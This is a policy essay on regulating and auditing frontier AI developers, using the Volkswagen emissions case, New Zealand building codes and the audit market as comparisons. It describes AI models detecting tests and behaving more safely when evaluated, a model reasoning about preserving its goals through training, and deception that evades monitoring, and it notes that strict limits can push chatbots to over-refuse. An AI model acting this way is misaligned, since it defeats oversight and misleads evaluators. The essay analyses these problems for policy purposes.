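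Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, treats the carmaker's emissions scandal as a failure of performance-based regulation, because the law limited pollution and let carmakers decide how to meet the limit. But the authorities enforced the limit with a fixed test, and Volkswagen designed its cars to pass it. If companies know exactly how a required result will be measured, the requirement can become a prescriptive mandate in practice.

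The fraud came to light because a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), paid for cars to be tested on the road. There were already reports that some European diesel cars passed their tests but polluted much more in ordinary driving. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the non-profit hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment. The researchers also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

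Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Neither the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) own checks on cars already in use nor the checks it required from manufacturers had shown a problem.

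The researchers, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), put the award for the project at about $69,000, roughly a third of the budget they had proposed. Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment. This makes open-ended testing look like a bargain, although the many searches that find nothing rarely make the news. It also mattered that ICCT chose and paid the testers, because a laboratory that hoped to certify Volkswagen's next model would have had little reason to test the cars on the road.

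The EPA should have been suspicious, because truck engine makers had done something similar in the 1990s. Their engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but on the highway, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix after a while, which increased pollution. The manufacturers denied using illegal devices, but agreed to pay $83 million after the EPA sued them in 1998. According to Coglianese and Nash, the trucks had by then emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides.

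Europe added road tests to its approval process from 2017. It had started planning them before the scandal broke. A working group was already preparing them by 2014, and its members supplied nearly all the European road data in ICCT (2014). For diesel cars built before the change, ICCT later found what it considered suspicious emissions in at least 77% of the tests and vehicle averages it analysed. Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove fraud, however. SEI, the Stockholm Environment Institute, notes that diesel vehicles also pollute more on the road for innocent reasons, such as broken equipment and poor maintenance.

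### AI models can notice tests too

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators repeatedly found that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. If a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, the result of a fixed test can be badly wrong.

A model might give dangerous answers to 5% of the annex's 2,000 questions, or 100 of them, when ordinary users ask. If it recognises 95% of the auditor's questions as part of a test and answers all of those safely, the auditor should expect 5% × 100 = 5 dangerous answers. The law allows ten, so the model would probably pass.

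Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that detected laboratory tests, but an AI model can come to behave differently in tests without its developer planning it. Models learn from enormous amounts of text and from training exercises that often look artificial, and a model may pick up the habit of being more careful with questions that look artificial too. The developer might not know about it. US law prohibited "defeat devices" in cars, but a similar ban would be hard to apply to a habit that nobody built. An auditor who searched the company's emails would find no evidence of a plan, and Cen and Alur note that tests of a model's answers can't show what its developer intended.

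Road tests would also be hard to copy. A car on a public road is in the same situation as a customer's car, so its software has few signs of a test to detect. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be to compare its answers in tests with its answers in a sample of real conversations. This could work for a common problem such as bad medical advice, if the auditor could protect users' privacy. But very few people ask for help with weapons, so the sample might contain no such requests. The auditor would then have to add an invented request to a real conversation, and the model might detect the change.

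### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A legislature could drop fixed tests and require only good results, as New Zealand did for buildings. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how the country replaced its prescriptive rules with a performance-based code that came into force in January 1993. The government wanted to make building cheaper and more innovative, so the code let builders use new materials and methods as long as the finished building performed well. Many builders used new kinds of exterior cladding, and thousands of buildings leaked.

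*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) gives several reasons. The required results were vague and included too little detail about keeping moisture out. There was no adequate system for approving products such as cladding, and the law didn't specify any inspections during construction. Developers could get a certificate from the local council or from a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and councils that wanted development were often reluctant to be strict. May calls the outcome a "race to the bottom", which is a fair description because certifiers competed for clients under a law that didn't clearly define a watertight wall.

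The results also came late. Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the leaks didn't become a national scandal until 2002, long after the certifiers had collected their fees. Insurers stopped covering the certifiers, which put many out of business, including the second-largest firm in Auckland. Owners of damaged buildings sued their local councils.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the leaky-home liability, about 6% of New Zealand's annual output. The estimates in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* range from that figure to NZ$33 billion, which assumes that 110,000 homes cost an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace.

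May doubts that the performance-based code itself caused the leaks. Similar problems occurred with cladding in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive, but the authorities there dealt with them sooner. Vancouver banned the method until Canada had updated its code. New Zealand also kept the performance-based approach after its own reviews. Its main mistake seems to have been giving builders freedom without arranging to find out quickly how they used it. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes weak feedback from the local authorities that ran the system, and adds that insurance and lawsuits failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks.

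An AI auditor working under a vague duty would be in much the same position as those certifiers. Suppose she certifies in 2028 that a model gives no "substantial help" to weapon builders. By the time anyone learns whether she was right, the developer may have withdrawn the model and she may have changed jobs.

### Which AI harms can anyone measure?

A required result works best if someone can observe the result directly. Coglianese and colleagues contrast pollution from a factory chimney, which an instrument can measure continuously, with oil spills and nuclear accidents. These accidents are so rare that a regulator has to predict how safe a plant is, usually with a model that the company and the regulator can argue about.

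Some AI harms can be measured, as with the chimney. A face-recognition system makes mistakes often enough for a tester with labelled photographs to count them. If she tries 10,000 faces and the system gets 2% of them wrong, the true error rate for similar faces is very likely between 1.7% and 2.3%. A hiring tool's selection rates can also be measured if the employer keeps proper records, and so can a self-driving car's crashes per million miles. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI in a car's brakes could take the same test as any other brakes. They expect such tests to be much harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people use them for too many different things.

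Other harms are common but hard to trace. Many people worry that social media contributes to self-harm among teenagers, but proving that an app caused any particular case is hard. A limit on the number of such cases would lead mostly to arguments about which ones to count. Chatbots that people use for emotional support raise the same problem.

Help with weapons of mass destruction is the hardest case. Even a model with an unacceptably high 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of going ten years without one, so a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. The regulator has to measure something else, such as how often skilled testers get dangerous answers. Once it specifies how to measure that, the developer can train its model to do well on the measurement.

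Measuring one thing can also make another worse. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of American medicine bottles, which had to be hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left them open, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Regulators eventually also required that adults be able to open the bottles. An AI developer facing a strict limit on dangerous answers could make its chatbot refuse ordinary chemistry questions, and an auditor would have no reason to report this unless the law also limited unnecessary refusals.

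### An easy plan, faithfully followed

A management-based mandate lets the government avoid choosing the right test or defining the right result. But the company then decides most of what the auditor will check, as in Illinois. A developer could promise to "review weapons risks every quarter", hold four half-hour meetings a year and file the minutes, and an auditor would correctly report full compliance. Coglianese and Lazer expect that where a regulator can't judge how well a company has planned, the company will probably write the plan that costs it least.

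Judging a plan takes more expertise than checking whether someone followed it. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and record whether they stay within it. May reports that many government inspectors didn't know enough microbiology to assess these plans. For E. coli, inspectors mainly confirmed that a plant had done its tests, and the target levels weren't enforceable. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems for well over a year, and inspectors took no action before the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef linked to an outbreak in 2002.

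A company that must act on whatever its planning reveals also has a reason to search less thoroughly. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, planning has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the company. That is worth $100,000 on average, so the company plans voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the company to make it at a cost of $2 million, the average falls to a loss of $100,000 and the company would rather not plan. A promise to fix every serious weakness could similarly make an AI developer search less for weaknesses, so the mandate has to require the search as well as the repairs.

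Coglianese and Crum nevertheless think that company plans should be the main way to regulate AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which are useful only if someone knows where the road goes, and company plans to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but requires a person to hold it. AI systems differ greatly in design and use, and a developer usually understands its own system better than a regulator does. If researchers discover a new way to attack chatbots, a developer can add the attack to its tests within a week, while a legislature might take two years to amend the annex.

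Some evidence suggests that such mandates work in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

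The Massachusetts result is less encouraging for AI than it looks. The state designed the planning to find changes that made economic sense for factories, which can save money by wasting fewer chemicals. An AI developer that finds a danger may instead have to delay a profitable model. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies can "go through the motions" and think that regulators or outside auditors must check them.

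A flexible plan also lets a developer weaken its tests, and Illinois's act allows this. A regulator could let developers add tests immediately but require approval before they drop or weaken one. This would keep most of the speed that Coglianese and Crum want, but the regulator would need staff who can tell a weaker test from a better one.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, already relies on company plans. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving the state power to verify what developers say about those practices. The state still has to decide how detailed the plans should be. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors can't enforce vague requirements consistently. But if the requirements are very detailed, companies lose the freedom that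 was the reason for using plans.

### Combining the three

Governments can mix these designs. American meat plants write their own plans but must also meet a fixed limit for salmonella, and inspectors still examine the carcasses. A law on AI and weapons could similarly start with the developer's plan and add a fixed minimum, tests that the developer hasn't seen, and time for open-ended searching.

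The fixed minimum would be a short list of tests that every developer must pass, whatever its plan says. This deals with the plans that are easiest to meet, at little cost. Coglianese and Crum suggest a rule of this kind for a different danger, requiring a chatbot to give information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for self-harm instructions. However, the cheapest auditors will sell only the minimum. The list also needs regular updates, or it will soon cover only dangers that every developer has already dealt with.

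A developer can't train its model on the exact test if the questions stay secret. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. An auditor who wants to keep a client is similarly tempted to leak the questions, so the regulator should choose them itself and give them to the auditor only on the day of the test.

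Even then, a developer can usually read whatever an auditor sends to the developer's computers. Suppose the regulator has 10,000 questions and draws 500 at random for each test. After four tests, a developer will have seen about 19% of the questions and will recognise about 93 of the next 500. If six developers each took four tests and pooled the questions they had seen, they would know about 71% of them. The regulator therefore has to keep writing new questions, or have the auditor run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor.

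Developers could reasonably object to failing a test whose contents they can't see. Examination boards deal with the same problem by publishing the syllabus and old papers. A regulator could likewise publish the subjects, the grading rules and the questions it has retired. Secrecy keeps the current questions from the developer, but a model may still recognise a new question as a test.

Reserved hours would help most with dangers that nobody has thought of. If every audit had to include 40 hours of open-ended searching, the $18,000 bid in the earlier example would no longer satisfy the law, and the more thorough auditor wouldn't lose the contract for doing the search. But a regulator can count hours much more easily than judge effort. The cheapest firm might give the work to a junior employee who spends the week copying well-known attacks from the internet.

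Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and use strong financial incentives only in the first. A legislature could partly solve the problem by having one firm do the listed checks at a competitive price and another do only the searching for a fixed fee. The second firm couldn't neglect the search in favour of the checklist, but it could still be lazy, so it should have to keep a log of everything it tried. An experienced tester could tell fairly quickly from the log whether the attempts were varied and intelligent, though not what they had missed.

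Reserved searching would probably be the most valuable addition to a law like Illinois's, which already relies on company plans. The few developers that law covers can easily afford 40 hours of it, and could afford far more. A small employer that pays $5,000 for an audit of its hiring tool couldn't afford 40 hours. At $300 an hour, that much searching for each of 3,000 such employers would cost $36 million a year, and much of the money would be spent examining the same few products repeatedly. It would make more sense to require one long search from each company that sells the software, and only a short fixed check of how each employer uses it.

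## Who can audit frontier AI developers, and what evaluators find without a mandate

Even when a law reserves 40 hours for open-ended searching, the work requires people who know how to search. From 2028, every large developer in Illinois will also need someone to check its safety framework, and few organisations can do both jobs well. Checking a framework takes patience with records and a willingness to annoy a client, while finding a dangerous ability takes long experience of how models behave.

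### The possible suppliers

Large accountancy and consulting firms have the most experience with the first job. They sell attestation, a signed opinion on whether a company's statements about itself are accurate, based on company records and interviews with staff. EY's revenue was $53.2 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a $500,000 audit would be about 0.001% of it.

Professional services firms' conflicts of interest come from their other business with AI developers. In October 2025, Deloitte announced that it would give more than 470,000 staff access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two months later, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is now also one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

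Specialist evaluation organisations know the models best. METR tests what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports, Apollo Research tests for deception, and SecureBio studies whether models could help someone misuse biology. These organisations are small and rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. That total includes staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Although the institute doesn't rely on developers for funding, it needs their permission to test unreleased models.

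An evaluator can also be close to a developer without taking its money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

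Security testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission and report how they did it. Some, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, specialise in getting past a model's safeguards. Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for developers, announced $80 million of investment in September 2025. Customers usually hire security testers to find their own weaknesses, so security testing is closer to risk discovery than accountancy is. However, testers still depend on their clients for access and repeat business.

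The trade is also large, with 2,603 firms in Britain and revenue of £14.7 billion, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*. But far fewer firms protect AI systems: the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites a 2026 study that found 111 providers of AI security, up from 66 in 2025. And testers who can judge whether a model could be stolen may not be able to judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

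Companies such as Credo AI and Holistic AI sell governance software, which keeps a client's policies, test results and legal duties in one place. Subscriptions bring in steady income from many clients. But as with New York's bias-audit programs, the software usually depends on what the client uploads, and a seller has little reason to make a paying client look bad. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum review which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The review mostly covered tools published by governments and international bodies, so it is weak evidence about commercial software.

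Certification companies check whether a client meets a published standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that one of them, Schellman, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a system for managing risks, but not that any of its models is safe. In Britain, BSI sells certificates and also tests clients' algorithms and data. BSI is also the national standards body, so it earns money by checking companies against standards it helps write.

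### Why the right people are hard to hire

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the Illinois act describes a profession that doesn't exist. They expect accountancy firms to hire technical staff easily but have trouble fitting knowledge of frontier models into auditing methods that meet their profession's rules. Evaluation organisations have the opposite problem, because they test models but don't do compliance audits. Malackowski and Malackowski co-founded AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company that could gain if Illinois needs a new kind of auditor.

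They also write that the act forbids evaluators from auditing a developer they have research ties with. This seems to overstate the ban, which covers financial interests, and an unpaid research partnership isn't obviously one.

Stricter rules on independence would exclude more people. Many experts on frontier models own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there, and they can't easily sell those shares while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of the company but let them help if they disclose their holdings. People who left a developer recently could do narrow technical jobs within a larger audit.

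Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client would also be hard to copy from other industries. Commonly, no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Even if all its clients pay equal fees, an auditor needs at least seven to stay below 15%, so one that worked only for the six frontier developers in the earlier example could not comply.

One solution is for an accountancy firm to lead the audit and hire specialists to test the models. But the lead firm might sign conclusions it doesn't understand, and each firm could blame the other for a missed danger. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, and they note that personal signatures have improved financial audits.

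Nobody has yet settled what an individual auditor should know. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in or near AI assurance, the British term for checking and reporting whether AI systems can be trusted. The interviewees agreed that the work takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each an auditor needs or who should certify that an auditor has it.

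Some audit work may need good interviewing more than expertise in neural networks. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed interview questions for everyone involved with an AI system, from managers to users, and a grid for scoring how well the organisation had built and run the system. They tried this method on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. Six outside experts thought the method was broadly sound. This is early evidence, since the researchers tested their own method and neither tool resembled a frontier model.

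Illinois alone wouldn't need many auditors. If a team of six spent six months on each of six developers, the audits would take 18 person-years, which is a year's work for nearly all of METR's staff at the low end of the estimate. But METR's staff now look for dangers voluntarily, and if they took on all six audits, they might have to give up most of that research to check whether developers had kept their promises. A mandate can therefore lead evaluators to find fewer risks even while it brings more money into the field.

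### What the British market figures measure

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK that year. They employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy, net of what they bought from other firms.

Most of these firms couldn't audit a frontier developer. Only 84 specialise in assurance, while 225 are AI developers, 182 sell assurance alongside other things, and 33 use AI and check it in-house. An AI developer would be an odd choice to audit a competitor. The specialists are mostly small, and their main customers include banks and drug companies. Much of what the industry sells is advice, training and software.

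The number of specialists rose from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84, which suggests fast growth, though the two studies may have counted differently. Customers also seem to know compliance audits much better than red-teaming. In a survey of business leaders for DSIT, 94% were familiar with compliance audits and 35% with red-teaming.

The forecasts deserve less trust than the counts. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the market's size for the UK government, as described in its *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. In November 2024, DSIT wrote that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. Ten months later, the government's roadmap forecast £18.8 billion by 2035, assuming that barriers to using AI would fall. Both forecasts start from the same 2024 estimate and imply annual growth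 of roughly 18.5% and 30%, respectively, for eleven years.

In June 2026, the British government launched a consortium to develop an AI assurance profession. The announcement from BCS, the professional body that leads it, includes the £18.8 billion forecast, which is nearly nineteen times the 2024 figure. It also quotes a director of the trade association techUK, who expects the market to grow six-fold if barriers fall. These forecasts both come from supporters of the industry and differ by a factor of three, so neither gives legislators a reliable basis for predicting how many auditors will exist.

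The consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that assurance work needs. The government considered accrediting assurance firms first but decided the market wasn't mature enough, partly because few standards existed to accredit them against. It also admitted in its roadmap that the quality of the services on sale was unclear.

### A plan for auditing frontier developers

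A January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues gives a detailed plan for what a frontier audit should contain. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to research policy at OpenAI and launched a non-profit called AVERI that month to promote such audits (Fortune, 2026). AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies (The Decoder). It plans to run pilots but doesn't mainly want to be an auditor itself (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. All three organizations could gain work from the plan, although the authors don't speak for their employers.

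The plan has eight principles. The first is to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. This range is much wider than the catastrophic risks in Illinois's act. The second is to examine the whole company, because an auditor could correctly report that a developer's main chatbot is well protected while the developer's own staff use a version with fewer safeguards and access to more of the company's systems.

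Under the other principles, auditors would have deep but secure access, be independent and expert, use methods another auditor could repeat, and report clearly. They would also keep monitoring the company, so that a finding expires when the system changes. Each report would state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
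|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, including some with filters off; selected documents; a few staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; test logs; computing records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
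| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, fairly soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment in the necessary technology.

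Cost is the easiest objection to answer, since even a $1 million audit is a small expense for the companies that Illinois covers. The same cost could stop a small start-up from releasing a model, which is a good reason to exempt small companies from the deeper levels of auditing.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because developers don't want outsiders to copy their models and evaluators don't want developers to see their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution that AVERI tried in August 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look inside. Both sides could confirm which program would run there before AVERI sent in encrypted questions. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers and grade them.

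This makes the secret tests in the previous section look more practical. However, Flash-Lite is a small model, far from the frontier, and the questions came from an existing set of safety prompts. An enclave also can't help an auditor who needs to interview an engineer or read meeting minutes.

The shortage of people is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues accept that outside organisations couldn't immediately meet the demand if every frontier developer wanted the highest levels, though they think the lower levels are within reach. They also warn that too much demand too early would encourage auditors to churn out poor work. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless they can't find qualified evaluators.

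Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a different objection. He distinguishes producing facts about a model, for example by testing it, from judging whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ and most of the important facts will come from the company anyway. This suggests that a state could license two narrower professions instead of waiting for one that can do both jobs.

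### What evaluators found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest hacking test on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The test used a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both compromised the network without human help in every run that finished. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

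A real company might be harder to attack. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the institute thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. An annual audit from that spring would have badly understated what the best models could do by December. Krywko writes more generally in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

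Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo did not find it pursuing a bad goal. But a model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to keep that goal through training.

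METR does more of the second kind of work in Shlegeris's distinction. Over the past year it has written several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For its earlier review of the sabotage report, METR read the unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* combines its own tests with evidence from companies. METR deliberately makes the companies very hard to compare and doesn't always name the one behind a finding. Companies may share more on those terms, but customers can't use the report to choose the safest company.

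None of this proves that evaluations make models safer. The best evidence that they do comes from tests before release, when a developer can still change its plans. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes have found safety problems in their tests, which developers then fixed before releasing the model.

### Would an Illinois audit have required this work?

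If the Illinois audit duty had been in force in 2026, it probably wouldn't have required the hacking test. The auditor would have checked only the tests OpenAI had promised. Those tests could have used a much easier network, and OpenAI wouldn't have had to invite outsiders to run any of them.

The Apollo finding is even further from what the act requires. Apollo noticed a behavior that few people would have thought to put on a checklist. A developer could promise in its framework to have outsiders read samples of a model's reasoning, but it could also leave this out. The act also might not cover Z.ai, depending on the company's revenue.

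METR's reviews are the closest to an Illinois audit, because both compare a developer's public statements with private evidence. Illinois auditors would make this comparison partly because the act bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act would add value by covering every large developer, not only those that volunteer. It seems likely to spread METR's kind of document review across the industry, but it does little to ensure that anyone does the work of the other two.

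### Access on the developer's terms

Voluntary evaluation has found more than most compliance audits would, but developers decide how much of it happens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, its members bring in outside assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful, and aim to share only the minimum information necessary. Developers have good reasons to be careful, because a leak could help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can't tell from such a policy whether a developer is being careful or hiding something.

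Most evaluators have only the access that any customer can buy. Brundage and colleagues report that those who test a model before its release rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Some companies won't commit to keeping the evaluator's questions out of training data, which could make later tests unreliable. Others have changed a model during an evaluation without telling the evaluator. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, also says that outside evaluators are short of resources and can see little of how developers build their models.

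The UK institute published its hacking results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers could use the model before they could see the results. OpenAI may have seen them earlier.

Whether evaluators can publish their findings often depends on a confidential contract. Some developers mention outside testers without naming them, so outsiders can't ask the testers whether the developer described their findings fairly. An evaluator that publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. Shlegeris says that Redwood is less exposed to this pressure than others because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers.

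Evaluators without access also have to decide how to treat what a company doesn't disclose. If they make their best guess, a company with bad news does better by hiding it. If they assume the worst, the company can say the evaluators don't know what they are talking about. For example, Shlegeris writes that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees then found the scores less credible. A mandate that gives the auditor a right to the evidence removes much of this dilemma.

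Anthropic went further than the usual arrangement in October 2026, when it announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the idea to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

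SE Gyges objects that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The second point seems right. Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending access would probably bring Anthropic bad publicity, which gives METR some protection, though less than a law would.

Illinois auditors will have a legal right of access, but it may cover only documents, so a METR employee at Anthropic may see more than an Illinois auditor could demand to see. The broader right of access in the federal FRONTIER Act would prevent a developer from shutting out an auditor whose findings it disliked.

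## Rules on payment, checking and liability that reward finding faults

A right of access stops a developer from shutting out its auditor, but doesn't give the auditor a reason to search hard. An auditor usually earns the same fee whether or not they find a serious fault, and pleases the client more by finding nothing. Lawmakers can change that by deciding who pays auditors, who checks their work, who can sue them, and what reward someone gets for finding a fault.

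### Paying from a common fund

Under a levy, every developer above some threshold pays a set amount into a fund, and a public office uses the money to hire auditors. The developer pays the same amount whether its report is good or bad. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could greatly enlarge the field. If six developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02% would raise $20 million a year, nearly seven times the cost of the six light audits in the earlier Illinois example.

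Paying auditors from a fund does little if the developer still picks the auditor, because it can still choose a lenient one. A fund also gives power to whoever controls its budget. If legislators vote on the levy every year, developers can lobby for a smaller one after a harsh round of reports. A formula that fixes the levy for several years would make this harder. If an industry body ran the fund, it would be tempted to hire the auditors its members like.

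Fees also arrive too late to build a new firm, because an evaluator needs staff and tools before it has a client. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, propose that the EU's AI Office and member states pay for some of this through grants and competitions. They also propose that the AI Office accredit assessors, and that a developer could skip outside assessment only if it searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. A developer could spend those four weeks looking in the wrong places, so the AI Office would be a better judge of whether anyone was available.

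### Assigning auditors without wasting skill

If a public office assigns auditors, they no longer lose clients by writing harsh reports. Reforms that included assigning auditors this way made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but a US plan to assign credit rating agencies never took effect.

The main objection to assigning auditors is that it removes the reward for skill. If an office hands out work by lottery, the best team of testers gets no more of it than the worst, and has no reason to pay for a brilliant researcher. This matters a lot for risk discovery but little for compliance audits, which many competent firms could do equally well. However, letting developers choose their auditors doesn't reliably reward skill at finding faults either, because a developer may prefer a firm that finishes quickly.

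The office could keep the lottery but give better auditors a higher chance of being drawn. Suppose the office tests three firms, and they find 60%, 40% and 20% of the faults. If each firm has an equal chance, each gets a third of the work on average, and audits find 40% of faults on average. If each firm's chance is proportional to its score, the best firm gets half the work and the average rises to about 47%. Giving all the work to the best firm would raise the average to 60%, but then every developer's model would have the same gaps in its testing, and the other two firms would probably close. New firms have no score, so the office would have to reserve some work for them.

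Fixed terms have a similar effect even when the developer chooses the first auditor. An auditor with a four-year contract that neither side can end early or renew has no reason to fear dismissal. The developer can still choose a lenient firm at the start, and an auditor near the end of the term may hope for a job with the developer. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. With only a few hundred specialists in the field, a long waiting period could leave some of the best unable to work.

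A ban on selling advice to audit clients is aimed at accountancy firms that earn far more from advising a developer than from auditing it. But if such a firm has to choose, it will keep the advisory work and give up the audit, so a strict ban could remove the largest firms from the audit market. The ban should also let an auditor who finds a fault explain how to repair it, as long as nobody pays her to do the repair.

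### Second searches and planted faults

The office can't tell from any of this which auditors are good. A second search alone can't show whether the first team was honest, but the overlap between the two sets of findings is useful.

Suppose that one team finds *a* faults, a second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same. If the teams worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the total number of faults is roughly

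*total* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

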